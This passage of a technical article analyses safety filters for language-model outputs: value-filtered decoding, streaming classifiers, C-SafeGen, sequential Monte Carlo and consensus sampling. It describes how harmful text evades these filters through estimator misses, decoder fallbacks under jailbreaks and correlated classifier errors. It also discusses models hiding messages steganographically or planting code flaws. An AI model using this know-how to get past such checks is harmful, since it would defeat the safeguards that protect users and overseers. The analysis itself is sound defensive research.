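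The probability of a safe ending is therefore at least τ at every point the filtered generator can reach. If the values were exact, the generator could also never complete an unsafe response, because a finished unsafe response has a value of 0, which is below any positive threshold. It also could not get stuck after accepting a token, because a prefix whose value reaches the threshold must have at least one next token that does too. The threshold would only determine how early the filter steered away from unsafe responses.

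The other main theorem concerns responses that didn't need changing. An unnecessary intervention occurs when the filter removes a token from a response that the generator would have finished safely. If s is the overall probability that the generator's response is safe, then

P(value falls below τ at some point | response ends safely) ≤ τ/(1 − τ) × (1 − s)/s.

(The paper writes the last factor as an average over prompts, weighted towards those that tend to produce safe responses. That average simplifies to this ratio.)

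For a fixed prompt, the proof tracks the odds of a bad ending, (1 − V)/V, as the generator writes. Among responses that end safely, these odds behave like a fair game, in that their average after the next token equals their current value. By Ville's inequality, a fair game that starts at 1 and never goes negative has at most a 1 in k chance of ever reaching k. Safe responses therefore rarely look very dangerous partway through.

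For a generator that is safe 86 per cent of the time, the bound is about 4 per cent at a threshold of 0.2, 16 per cent at 0.5 and 65 per cent at 0.8. The bound gives no information once the threshold reaches s. In the running example, s is 0.40 and the bound at 0.5 is 150 per cent, although only 3 per cent of the safe responses begin with A.

### Calibrating an estimated value

All these theorems assume that the decoder has access to the true prefix value, which it never does. Einbinder and colleagues estimate this value with a small neural network that takes the generator's hidden state as input. The estimates were far from exact, with an average gap between the predicted probability of safety and the observed frequency (the expected calibration error) of 0.13 to 0.20, depending on the dataset and how much of the response had been generated.

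Calibrating the threshold on held-out data recovers one of the guarantees. The generator answers new prompts, and the developer keeps only the n responses judged safe and records the lowest estimated value in each. A threshold would have interrupted exactly the responses whose lowest estimate falls below it. The developer chooses α, the share of safe responses that the filter may interrupt, and takes the highest threshold that would interrupt at most ⌊(n + 1)α⌋ − 1 of the n responses, where the brackets mean rounding down. With 860 safe responses and α = 0.05, the threshold may interrupt at most 42.

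The probability of an unnecessary intervention is then at most α, however poor the estimator, provided that future safe responses resemble the calibration set. But the guarantee doesn't limit how many unsafe responses get through. An estimator that returned random numbers would also satisfy it, and would miss many of them. A better estimator allows a higher threshold for the same α and so catches more unsafe responses, although the theorem doesn't guarantee this improvement.

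### The experiments

Einbinder and colleagues tested three generators (Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma 4 E4B) on prompts from three safety datasets (HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF). They trained the estimator on 5,000 prompts with 16 or 24 sampled responses each, and used the same estimator for every method they compared. The table shows results for different values of α on two of the datasets. Without a filter, 84 per cent of responses on HH-RLHF and 86 per cent on BeaverTails were harmless.

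| α (share of safe responses the filter may disturb) | Harmless, HH-RLHF | Harmless, BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83.0% | 86.5% |
| 0.25 | 89.5% | 85.5% |
| 0.45 | 93.5% | 90.0% |
| 0.65 | 96.0% | 92.5% |
| 0.85 | 96.0% | 95.0% |

With α at 0.05, the filter made no measurable difference to safety. Safety clearly improved on both datasets only when the filter was allowed to alter nearly half of the safe responses, so the headline guarantee is strongest at the settings where the filter has the least effect. Altering a response usually means continuing with different words rather than refusing, so the high limit is less drastic than it sounds.

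The filtered responses stayed closer to the generator's own than those of the competing methods. Helpfulness at a given level of safety was similar or sometimes better, though on PKU-SafeRLHF the filter had no advantage. (The helpfulness judge had instructions to count compliance with a harmful request as helpful and a moral refusal as unhelpful.)

In theory, an error in an estimate affects the filter only if it moves a token across the threshold. At τ = 0.5, no token in the running example has a value between 0.4 and 0.6, so errors of up to 0.1 would change nothing. Under the tilt at its strongest setting, the same errors can shift up to 46 per cent of the probability. In a separate test of the filter's robustness to errors, the researchers added random noise to the estimates at every token and compared the filter with controlled decoding. The table gives the share of harmless responses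 without added noise and at the highest noise level, where the noise had twice the spread of the estimates.

| Dataset | No control | Filter | Controlled decoding | Filter, most noise | Controlled decoding, most noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 0.84 | 0.935 | 0.905 | 0.945 | 0.890 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.76 | 0.935 | 0.795 | 0.875 | 0.795 |
| BeaverTails | 0.86 | 0.925 | 0.885 | 0.895 | 0.870 |

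Across five noise levels and three datasets, the filter did better than controlled decoding in 14 of 15 cases. This is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because controlled decoding ran at λ = 0.2, its mildest setting, while the filter's α was between 0.45 and 0.85. Einbinder and colleagues chose these values because they implied similar thresholds, but a tilt this mild can't lower an unsafe token's probability much, even with perfect value estimates. The standard errors were about 2 points, so the 3-point gap on HH-RLHF could be chance, but the 14-point gap on PKU-SafeRLHF is too large for that. Random noise is also an easier test than an attacker, who would search for harmful text that the estimator overrates.

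The same language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, labelled the responses used to train the estimator and graded the final outputs, so the estimator may have learned the model's systematic errors, which the grades would not reveal. After adjusting the model's instructions to bring its judgements closer to human labels, the researchers agreed with it on 256 of 280 examples. The 9 per cent disagreement rate is higher than the 6.5 per cent of filtered responses on HH-RLHF that the model still marked as unsafe.

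### How unsafe text gets past the filter

The filter sets the probability of low-value tokens to zero, but some unsafe responses remained because the estimator misjudged them. Einbinder and colleagues measured how well it classified responses at a cut-off of 0.5. Given only the first quarter of each response, it recognised 70 per cent of one class on HH-RLHF and 53 per cent on BeaverTails. The paper doesn't name the class, but the figures fit only if it is the unsafe one. The estimator therefore missed 30 per cent of unsafe responses on HH-RLHF and 47 per cent on BeaverTails at the stage when steering is easiest.

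An unsafe token misclassified as safe passes the filter unchanged. Suppose the estimator gives A a score of 0.51 instead of 0.02. At a threshold of 0.5, all four tokens pass, and A keeps its original probability of 0.60. Multiplying by the score would lower A to 0.44, and multiplying by the score's fifth power, as DIRECTOR does, would lower it to about 0.06. A hard threshold is therefore better than a product when the score is on the correct side of the threshold, and worse when it is slightly on the wrong side.

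The practical algorithm also gives up the exact zero in another way. Scoring every token in the vocabulary would be slow, so the decoder draws up to K candidates from the generator, 40 in the experiments, and writes the first one that passes. If none passes, it writes the candidate with the highest estimated value, even though that value is below the threshold. The chance that all K candidates fail is

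(1 − Z)^K.

In the example, Z is 0.40, so 40 failures in a row would happen about once in a billion steps. But if a jailbreak reduces the generator's total probability for acceptable tokens to 1 per cent, all 40 candidates fail 67 per cent of the time, and the decoder then outputs a token that its estimator has rejected. The fallback is therefore most frequent when the generator most needs controlling, whereas a full mask would still exclude every rejected token.

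In the experiments, the fallback rate was below 10 per cent in nearly every setting. The exception was α = 0.85 on HH-RLHF, where it was about 70 per cent for both K = 10 and K = 80. Judging by the standard errors, these rates seem to count responses, not tokens. Harmlessness didn't suffer at α = 0.85, presumably because the threshold was so high that a candidate just below it was still quite safe. However, the experiments used ordinary dataset prompts rather than attacks designed to leave no acceptable candidate.

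Sometimes the filter made a response less safe. When asked how to make Molotov cocktails, the unfiltered Mistral model refused and suggested safe hobbies. The filter changed one phrase of that refusal, and the response then went on to describe the device. The judge marked this response as unsafe. With exact values, the filter could never have completed the unsafe response, so either the estimator gave some of the text too high a value or the fallback allowed it.

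### Zero for a token, for flagged text and for harm

These failures are easier to place if three claims stay separate, because a system can satisfy one without satisfying the next.

| Claim | What would make it true | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Zero for a token | A hard mask at every step | The same meaning in other tokens |
| Zero for whatever the classifier flags | Removing or blocking every flagged text, with no fallback | Harmful text the classifier misses |
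| Zero for harm | A classifier that flags every harmful response, and a system that blocks all of them | Nothing harmful |

With exact values, value-filtered decoding would set the probability of harmful text to exactly zero. With estimated values and a mask over the whole vocabulary, it would set the probability of flagged text to zero. The published algorithm does neither, because its fallback can output a flagged token.

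Let F be the set of responses the classifier flags and U the set of unsafe responses. Blocking sets the probability of F to zero, but unsafe responses outside F are still possible. The decoder cannot remove them, because its only information about harm is the classifier's verdict. The probability of an unsafe response is therefore zero only if F contains all of U. A classifier could ensure this by flagging every response, but then the system would never answer.

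The replacement for a blocked response also affects how much harm remains. Suppose the generator writes unsafe responses 60 per cent of the time, and the classifier flags 95 per cent of those and no safe ones. Unflagged unsafe responses then make up 3 per cent of the generator's output. If the system replaces each blocked response with a fixed refusal, 3 per cent of users receive something unsafe. If it instead redraws until a response passes, the share rises to about 7 per cent, because only 43 per cent of the generator's responses pass and the unsafe 3 per cent are among them. Redrawing gives more users an answer, but it increases safe and unsafe responses by the same factor.

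### Stopping a response as it streams

Chat systems usually show a response while the generator is still writing it, so a classifier that runs only on the finished response may flag text after the user has read it. The system can instead buffer the whole response, which prevents this but removes the speed advantage of streaming. At 50 tokens a second, for example, the user would wait 12 seconds to see the first word of a 600-token response.

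A streaming output classifier scores the response after each token and stops it when the evidence is strong enough. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026) describes a small classifier of this kind from Astroware AI, with 0.8 billion parameters. It cites an earlier system, Constitutional Classifiers, which protects a frontier model in the same way but whose weights are not public. It also reports that classifiers now check both prompts and responses in most commercial deployments.

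HaloGuard 2.0 takes the prompt and the response so far and estimates the probability that the response is unsafe. It flags the response as unsafe if that probability reaches 0.975 at any token, or is at least 0.70 for two tokens in a row. The higher threshold catches short harmful answers, and the lower one catches gradual drift. Once a response is flagged, later tokens can't reverse the verdict.

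How much the user sees before the response is stopped depends on the application. If it shows each token as it is generated, the user has already seen everything up to the alarm, including the text that triggered it. If it holds each chunk until the check is complete, as Frost's system does, it withholds the last chunk but not the earlier ones. A recipe with five steps might stop after four. Stopping the response sets the probability of any continuation to zero, but it can't do this for text already on the screen.

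Lenin and colleagues also leave the next step to the application, which can end the response there, replace the remainder with a safe completion, or let the response finish and send it for review. The last option blocks nothing, so a system can run an output classifier without setting any probability to zero.

Partial text is also hard to judge. An opening such as "To synthesise this compound, you would first need" can lead to a refusal, a textbook overview or a working procedure. The first version of the classifier judged the prompt instead. In its training data, 98 per cent of the unsafe responses were unsafe from the first token, so it could score well without reading further. When given one safe and one unsafe answer to the same prompt, it classified both correctly in only 13.9 per cent of pairs.

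They corrected this with 106,043 further responses, in which each safe answer had an unsafe counterpart and about half the unsafe answers began harmlessly. The pairing mattered because an earlier attempt without it, which relabelled 19,033 borderline responses as safe, halved the classifier's rate of false alarms but also reduced the share of harmful text it caught by 17 percentage points. After the correction, false alarms on six test sets fell from 1,465 to 912. The table gives the error rates on three of them.

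| Test set | Unsafe responses missed | Safe responses stopped |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 30.1% | 4.9% |
| XSTest-Response | 6.4% | 5.4% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 7.9% | 27.0% |

On WildGuardTest, the classifier missed about 85 unsafe responses. A system that blocked everything the classifier flagged would have set the probability of flagged text to exactly zero and still released nearly a third of the unsafe responses. On Aegis 2.0, the classifier missed far less, but the same system would have interrupted more than one in four safe responses.

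Even these rates are probably optimistic. Lenin and colleagues chose the alarm limits on the same six test sets. To check the effect, they chose the limits on one half of each set and tested on the other, which lowered their overall score only from 83.6 to 83.3. But they had also used the classifier's errors on those sets to decide what corrective data to write, and splitting the sets afterwards doesn't correct for that. They did screen the new data for copies of the test responses.

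Error rates on a test set also don't show what share of a classifier's stops would be correct in deployment. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 responses are harmful and that the WildGuardTest rates apply. The classifier would stop 70 harmful responses and about 4,900 harmless ones, so fewer than 2 per cent of its stops would be correct. The false-alarm rate on everyday conversation may well be lower, since this test set contains many safe answers to alarming prompts. A developer would still need a very low rate to make automatic stopping tolerable, and raising the limits to achieve it would make the classifier miss more harmful responses.

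### What C-SafeGen certifies

Some systems rewrite the flagged part instead of ending the response. Kang, Chen and Li (2026), in *C-SafeGen*, divide the text into claims, which are roughly sentences, and check each completed claim with a safety classifier. If the classifier flags a claim, the system deletes it and regenerates it from the last approved point. After too many failed attempts, the system adds random noise to the generator's stored internal state to make the next attempts more varied. Since a system can't take back a sentence that the user has read, it has to hold each claim until the check is complete.

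The paper's safety certificate covers only the average risk estimated by the classifier, although the paper calls its output certifiably safe. The paper defines an output's risk as one minus the classifier's probability that the output is safe. The developer runs the system on a calibration set, averages these risks, and applies a statistical inequality to get an upper bound that holds with a chosen level of confidence. The theorem's wording refers to the risk of a single output, but the proof bounds the average.

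This bound can't be zero with a finite sample. If all N calibration outputs had a risk score of exactly zero, the bound at 95 per cent confidence would be

1 − 0.05^(1/N),

which is about 0.6 per cent for N = 500. More data lowers it, but it never reaches zero.

A low bound on the classifier's score also does not imply a low rate of harm. Suppose 10 in every 100 responses are harmful, but the classifier gives every response a risk of 0.01. With enough data, the certified risk would be close to 1 per cent, while the actual rate would be 10 per cent. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate depends heavily on the classifier's quality and coverage, and that new kinds of attack after deployment could invalidate it.

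The choice of classifier makes this a serious limitation. In the main comparison, C-SafeGen used ShieldGemma-9B both to check the claims and to measure the remaining risk. Lenin and colleagues compare classifiers on six test sets, and ShieldGemma-9B has the lowest average F1 of all the models listed, 62 out of 100. F1 accounts for both missed harm and false alarms. C-SafeGen had the lowest risk of the methods tested on two sets of jailbreak prompts, as one would expect of a system that rewrites its text until it passes the same classifier that measures its risk. Checking sentence by sentence does save work, since C-SafeGen took about 7 seconds per prompt, compared with more than 40 for writing ten complete responses and keeping the best.

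Kang and colleagues prove that their method gives every flagged output a probability of zero, but the proof assumes that the system doesn't use the random disturbances and that any response with a flagged opening is itself flagged. They also claim that the method exactly reproduces the distribution that results from removing all flagged responses and rescaling the probabilities of the rest.

The second claim doesn't follow. Suppose a response has two sentences, and the generator opens with X or Y equally often. Both openings pass the check. After X, half of the possible second sentences are flagged, and after Y none are. Removing the flagged responses and rescaling would reduce the probability of X from one half to one third. C-SafeGen keeps the approved opening and rewrites only the second sentence, so X still begins half of all responses. Both procedures give flagged responses zero probability,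 but C-SafeGen chooses the riskier opening more often than the claimed distribution would.

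## From single tokens to whole responses

Harm is usually a property of a whole response, but most of the rules described so far act on one token at a time. To remove unsafe responses without otherwise changing what the generator writes, a decoder needs token-level corrections whose product is the right correction for the whole response, and exact prefix values provide these corrections.

### How the prefix values cancel

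Write V₀ for the prefix value before the first token and Vₜ for the value after t tokens. At each step, the decoder multiplies every candidate token's probability by Vₜ/Vₜ₋₁, the value after the token divided by the value before it. The results already add up to one, because a prefix's value is the average of the values one token later, weighted by the generator's probabilities. Each step is the one-token Bayes rule. Over a response of n tokens, the multipliers form the product

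(V₁/V₀) × (V₂/V₁) × … × (Vₙ/Vₙ₋₁) = Vₙ/V₀.

Every value except the first and the last appears once above a line and once below one, so it cancels. Mathematicians call this telescoping. Once the response is complete, nothing remains to predict, so Vₙ equals the verdict r(y), which is 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one. V₀ is the generator's overall chance of responding safely. The response therefore ends up with probability

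p(y) × r(y) / V₀.

This is exactly the generator's distribution conditioned on a safe response. Unsafe responses have probability zero, and safe ones keep their relative probabilities.

A system could get the same distribution without any prefix values by drawing complete responses until one is safe, but this is slow when safe responses are rare. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the generator picks the letters a, b and c equally often and any response containing c is unsafe. Only about one in 3,300 responses of 20 letters is safe. With exact prefix values, the decoder builds a safe response letter by letter, and two thirds of its draws at each step are usable.

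### Which step fails when the values are estimates

With an estimated value V̂, the cancellation fails when the decoder normalises. The decoder multiplies each token's probability by V̂ and divides by the sum of the results, Zₜ. If the values are exact, Zₜ equals the previous value, Vₜ₋₁. An estimate need not have this property, and the response's probability becomes

p(y) × V̂ₙ/V̂₀ × (V̂₀/Z₁) × (V̂₁/Z₂) × … × (V̂ₙ₋₁/Zₙ).

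Each factor in brackets should equal 1, and a long response has hundreds of them. Suppose the estimate in the three-letter example is 10 per cent too high whenever the latest letter is a, and otherwise correct. The decoder then picks the letter a 52.4 per cent of the time instead of 50. This changes the probability of any set of responses by at most about 6 percentage points when responses are ten letters long, and by at most about 55 points when they are 1,000 letters long. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the discrepancy grows at least in proportion to the error times the square root of the length, until it levels off.

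The letter c still never appears in this example, because the estimate for any text containing it is exactly zero. The accumulated errors distort the relative probabilities of acceptable responses but don't make an unacceptable one possible. An unsafe response has probability zero only if the estimate reaches zero at some point in the response, at the latest when it is complete. A classifier that ends in a sigmoid never outputs exactly zero, so unsafe responses keep a nonzero probability and the proportions among acceptable responses are still wrong.

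Rohatgi and colleagues also show that errors don't build up if the estimate is the exact value function for some other verdict. For example, if a decoder could calculate the exact probability that each prefix leads to a response a given classifier accepts, it would sample exactly from the generator's distribution over accepted responses, and the only remaining error would be the classifier's.

An estimate can also lag by one step, reacting to each token only after the decoder has chosen it. All the candidates at a given step then have the same score, so the decoder samples from the unmodified generator. The estimate still shows when the previous token was a mistake, so Rohatgi and colleagues let the decoder delete tokens as well as add them. Their method moves at random between longer and shorter prefixes, with probabilities that depend on the generator and the estimated values. In the long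 run, complete responses appear in the right proportions even if the estimates for partial ones are wrong. The method did better than simpler sampling on tasks such as matching brackets and writing Python test cases.

### A two-token example

Suppose the generator starts with X or Y, each with probability 0.5, and the second token decides whether the response is harmful. After X, 10 per cent of continuations are safe, and after Y, 90 per cent are. A mask that acts only when harm appears removes the harmful second tokens but leaves X and Y with probability 0.5 each.

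| Response | Generator | Mask at the second token | Conditioned on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, then safe | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| X, then harmful | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Y, then safe | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Y, then harmful | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

Conditioning multiplies X's probability by 0.1/0.5, lowering it from 0.5 to 0.1. Masking leaves X at 0.5, so the decoder writes X's safe ending ten times as often as the generator would. Text forced into an unlikely ending can read badly. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (2023) gives "US infl- ation is back" as an example of text produced by token masking.

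The mask is also less safe than checking complete responses if the detector sometimes misses harm. Suppose it detects only nine in ten harmful second tokens. After X, the surviving probability is 0.10 for safe tokens and 0.09 for harmful ones, so 47 per cent of responses that begin with X are harmful. After Y, the figure is about 1 per cent. Each opening still accounts for half of all responses, so the overall risk is 24 per cent. If the system instead applied the same detector to complete responses and redrew until one passed, the risk would be 9 per cent, because most responses beginning with X would fail the check.

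### Prefixes with no safe continuation

A decoder that masks only visible harm can also reach a prefix from which no safe response is possible, so the prefix has a value of exactly zero. For example, once a response contains a complete recipe for a poison, no later sentence can make it safe. More often, a safe ending is still possible but very unlikely.

With exact values, the decoder never enters a prefix with no safe continuation, because it multiplies the probability of the token leading there by zero. With estimates, it may enter one and reach a point where its mask removes every possible next token. It then has to stop, delete some of the text, or write a token it has rejected, as Einbinder and colleagues' fallback does.

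For rules that a computer can check mechanically, a decoder can avoid these prefixes with certainty even if its probabilities are only approximate. *Meta-Ctrl* (Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does this for robots that carry out household tasks. It expresses rules, such as opening the dishwasher before putting a plate in it, as a finite automaton, a set of states that tracks what has happened so far and what may come next. A small statistical model stands in for the language model and estimates the chance that the rest of the plan will obey the rules. The estimate is rough, but it is exactly zero whenever no continuation could obey them, which is enough for the decoder to avoid those prefixes with certainty.

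On 100 household tasks, Llama-3.1-8B alone produced only one plan that a simulator could execute, and it completed none of the tasks. With the rules enforced, the simulator could execute all 100 plans, but only 47 completed the task. The guarantee covered only the rules the researchers had written down. Nobody has a comparable set of states for harm in ordinary language, so a safety decoder has to rely on a classifier's estimates.

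### Normalising at every token or once per response

Masking and conditioning differ because they normalise at different points. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, call the results the local and the global product of experts. Let Φ(y) be a score of at least zero for a complete response, such as a safety verdict. The global product multiplies and normalises once:

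g(y) = p(y)Φ(y) / Z, where Z sums p(y)Φ(y) over all complete responses.

The local product rescales the probabilities at every token. If Lₜ is the sum at step t before rescaling, and the score of an empty text is 1, the response has probability

p(y)Φ(y) / (L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ).

The global constant Z is the same for every response, but each local constant Lₜ depends on the tokens already chosen. In the two-token example, L₂ is 0.1 after X and 0.9 after Y, so the local product multiplies the probability of the safe ending by 10 after X and by about 1.1 after Y. *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (2024) defines a similar pair of constants for decoding methods. The local and global products agree if the score for each partial text is its exact prefix value, because rescaling then has no effect.

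The same difference arises when a decoder multiplies a generator by a safe expert. Suppose both models begin with "Certainly" or "Sorry" equally often. After "Certainly", the generator continues harmfully 90 per cent of the time and the expert 10 per cent. After "Sorry", both give one standard refusal 90 per cent of the time and another safe ending 10 per cent. Multiplying the models' probabilities token by token leaves "Certainly" at 50 per cent, and half of those responses are harmful, so the overall risk is 25 per cent. Multiplying the probabilities of whole responses lowers "Certainly" to 18 per cent and the risk to 9 per cent, because the models' probabilities differ after "Certainly" but match after "Sorry".

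Normalising over whole responses isn't always safer. If the models agreed on what followed "Certainly" but worded their refusals differently, the same arithmetic would raise the probability of "Certainly" to 82 per cent.

Chan, Liu and colleagues, in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (March 2026), use GPT-2 to show the difference between multiplying probabilities token by token and multiplying them over whole responses. They combined its predictions for two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", hoping to get physicists who also write. The token-by-token product gave too much probability to "a great guy", because "a" is a likely next word under both prompts, and too little to "Carl Sagan". They then scored 200 completions with a single prompt about a favourite physicist and author. The log-probabilities under that prompt correlated at 0.96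 with those of the whole-response product, but at only 0.09 with those of the token-by-token product.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

Nobody can add up scores over all possible responses, so systems approximate the global product. Sequential Monte Carlo does this by writing several partial responses, called particles, at the same time. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, combine it with learned estimates of prefix value. Each particle starts with a weight of 1, and the system repeats three steps:

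1. Extend: each particle draws its next token, for example from the generator.
2. Reweight: the system multiplies each particle's weight by the estimated value after the new token divided by the estimated value before it.
3. Resample: the system draws a new set of particles of the same size, choosing each in proportion to its weight, and then makes the weights equal. Promising particles tend to be copied and the others tend to disappear.

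At the last token, the system uses the actual verdict instead of an estimate, so a finished response judged unsafe has a weight of zero. The system then picks one finished response at random, with probability proportional to its weight.

If ten particles in the two-token example split evenly between X and Y, then with exact values each X has a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and each Y a weight of 1.8. Resampling leaves about one X and nine Ys, which matches the correct proportions.

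Now suppose the estimate is useless, giving 0.5 for both openings. Resampling then leaves about five of each. But nine in ten X particles end harmfully and lose all their weight, compared with one in ten Y particles, so X again accounts for about a tenth of the remaining weight. Poor estimates therefore waste particles but don't change the distribution that the method approximates. Zhao and colleagues point out that the final weights reflect the complete response's actual score, whatever the intermediate estimates were. They also used the method to find undesirable responses from a model for safety testing.

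If the tokens come from a masked or reweighted generator, the system has to correct for that as well. Loula and colleagues choose tokens with a mask that is quick to compute, then multiply each particle's weight by Lₜ, which undoes the rescaling at that step. They tested this by translating questions into SQL, a database language. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 53.1 per cent alone and 55.9 per cent with a grammar mask. Correcting the weights raised the score to 59.7 per cent, and the full method, with resampling and a further check on column names, reached 62.0 per cent. The approach remains in use, for example in *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026).

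The approximation becomes exact only as the number of particles grows without limit. Loula and colleagues cite a result that, with weighting alone, the number of particles needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the target distribution and the one that supplies the tokens. If only 1 per cent of a generator's responses are safe and the value estimates carry no information, ten particles will all be unsafe about 90 per cent of the time, leaving the system with nothing to return.

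### Combining several language models

Chan and colleagues use sequential Monte Carlo to combine language models with one another. They take a power mean of the probabilities that the models give the same complete text, then normalise over all texts. The power means range from the minimum through the geometric mean and the average to the maximum. They prove that each mean minimises a weighted sum of divergences from the models, with a different divergence for each exponent. When the exponent is zero or below, a text has zero combined probability if any model gives it zero, and they describe these means as consensus-seeking.

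To combine models with different vocabularies, Chan and colleagues convert each one to predict the next byte, the unit in which computers store text. The probability of a string of bytes is the sum over all the token sequences that spell it. They approximate this sum by keeping only the most probable sequences. With ten particles, combining models byte by byte took 76 to 155 seconds per example, compared with about 5 seconds when the models shared tokens and 0.3 seconds for a single model.

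Chan and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Phi-4 on 100 examples from each of five tasks. They combined either one model under two prompts or two models under one prompt. The table shows the percentage of probability assigned to correct answers for Llama under two prompts, with ten particles. "Product" here means the equally weighted geometric mean.

| Task | Better prompt alone | Minimum | Product | Average | Maximum |
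|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 37.1 | 43.2 | 41.2 | 37.5 | 35.3 |
| Text to SQL | 36.9 | 42.4 | 41.9 | 39.3 | 38.1 |
| JSON (structured data) | 86.1 | 89.7 | 88.9 | 86.9 | 85.1 |
| School mathematics | 73.6 | 76.5 | 78.1 | 73.4 | 73.4 |
| Multiple choice (MMLU) | 58.3 | 57.2 | 54.5 | 49.7 | 46.8 |

The minimum and the product beat the better prompt on four of the five tasks. In theory, averaging can't do this, because a mixture's accuracy, like its risk, is the weighted average of its components' values. The mixture scored 39.3 on text to SQL, higher than either prompt, so the ten particles can't have reproduced the average exactly. Chan and colleagues report that the mixture's accuracy approached the mean of the two prompts as they added particles.

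Combining prompts by agreement didn't always improve accuracy. On school mathematics, Qwen scored 84.8 per cent with its better prompt and 66.8 with the other, but the minimum and the product of the two reached only 79.1 and 77.2. Chan and colleagues suggest that combining helps most when both components do moderately well on the same questions. Changing how often they resampled altered average accuracy by at most 0.8 points, so they attribute most of the improvement over token-by-token combination to the corrected weights.

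Chan and colleagues measured task accuracy and didn't test safety or open-ended conversation. The improvement may not carry over to these, because two safe models may word their refusals differently, unlike two models that reach the same number when they solve a sum.

### Repeated draws

If each response is independently unsafe with probability ε, the chance of at least one unsafe response in n draws is

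1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

In an earlier example, a system that replaced flagged responses with a fixed refusal still gave unsafe responses 3 per cent of the time. The probability that it would give at least one unsafe response in 100 independent draws is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent.

| Risk per response | 10 draws | 100 draws | 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 26% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
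| 1 in a million | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

To keep the chance below 1 per cent over 100 draws, the risk per response has to be about 1 in 10,000. The same formula applies to the tokens within a response if each carries its own risk.

The draws may not be independent if the 3 per cent is an average over different prompts. In the extreme case, 3 per cent of prompts always lead to harm and the rest never do, so repeating one randomly chosen prompt 100 times has only a 3 per cent chance of producing harm. But an attacker doesn't choose prompts at random and can try a new one whenever the last one fails.

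## Agreement among several models compared with one classifier's veto

If a system releases an output only when every component accepts it, each component has a veto, as in a product of experts. Agreement among models therefore has the same effect as a classifier's veto when a component gives the output exactly zero, but the two differ when none does. A classifier must recognise harm to block it, whereas agreement requires every model to give the output substantial probability.

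Kalai and colleagues designed their method for harms that nobody can recognise. A model can hide a message in ordinary-looking text or images (steganography), or plant a security flaw in a long program. They cite proofs that inspecting the output cannot reveal some of these messages. A classifier would pass an image that hides a credit card number, and the image would keep its full probability. But the model that hid the number gives that image a much higher probability than an ordinary image model does, so comparing the models' probabilities exposes the image.

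The comparison also rejects good outputs that only one model is likely to write. Kalai and colleagues accept this drawback because a lone brilliant model could also be the malicious one. They give the example of Dual EC DRBG, a random-number generator. The US standards agency NIST adopted it, and years later it turned out to contain a deliberate backdoor.

### Several classifiers with a veto each

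The simplest way to strengthen a veto is to add classifiers. Suppose two classifiers each miss 5 per cent of harmful responses and either can block. A harmful response gets through only if both miss it. That happens 0.25 per cent of the time if their errors are independent, and 5 per cent of the time if they miss the same responses. For two classifiers with the same miss rate m, and a correlation of ρ (rho) between their misses, the joint rate is

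m² + ρm(1 − m).

A correlation of only 0.1 raises it from 0.25 to 0.73 per cent, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 2.6 per cent.

False refusals accumulate because a harmless response has to pass every classifier. In the table, each classifier is assumed to wrongly block 4 per cent of harmless responses.

| Rule | Harm missed, independent errors | Harm missed, identical errors | Harmless responses blocked, independent errors |
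|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| Two, either can block | 0.25% | 5% | 7.8% |
| Three, any can block | 0.0125% | 5% | 11.5% |
| Three, two must object | 0.73% | 5% | 0.5% |

Blocking text only when at least two of three classifiers flag it leads to fewer misses and fewer false alarms than using a single classifier, but only if the classifiers' errors are largely independent. Classifiers often share training data or are trained on labels from the same language model, so they tend to miss the same things. An attacker makes this worse by searching for text that passes all of them, so error rates calculated by assuming independence apply, at best, to ordinary traffic.

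### How consensus sampling works

Kalai and colleagues call their method consensus sampling. It takes k language models, at least s of which the developer believes to be safe, without knowing which ones. (The integer s is unrelated to the safe expert's distribution, s(v).) The developer also sets a maximum number of rounds, R. Each round works as follows:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and have it write a complete response y.
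2. Compute the probability that each model gives y, and sort the results from lowest to highest.
3. Release y with probability g(y)/f(y), where g(y) is the average of the s lowest probabilities and f(y) is the average of all k.
4. If y is not released, start again. After R unsuccessful rounds, abstain.

A response always passes if all the models give it the same probability. If s is less than k, a response almost never passes if it was likely only under the model that generated it.

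The first step produces y with probability f(y), so a round releases y with probability f(y) × g(y)/f(y) = g(y). Let Z be the sum of g(y) over all responses. Each round releases an answer with probability Z, so the system abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R.

The safety theorem follows in two steps. For any set U of unsafe responses, one round releases something in U with probability Σ g(y), summed over U, and R rounds do so with at most R times that probability. Now take the s models with the lowest risk on U. For each y, the average of the s lowest probabilities can't exceed the average over these particular s models. Adding up over U gives

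q(U) ≤ R × Σ g(y) ≤ R × (average risk of the s safest models),

where q is the distribution of the system's output.

The proof uses no information about U, so the bound holds for every set of unsafe responses, including harms that nobody has thought of. It also does not assume that the models' errors are independent, whereas the figure of 0.25 per cent for two classifiers depended entirely on that assumption.

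The choice of s moves the rule between a veto for every model and a plain mixture. The table shows this for three models.

| s | A response has probability zero if | Risk is at most R times | Can one hostile model force abstention? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any model gives it zero | the lowest of the three risks | yes |
| 2 | at least two models give it zero | the average of the two lowest | not if the other two overlap |
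| 3 | all three give it zero | the average of all three | no |

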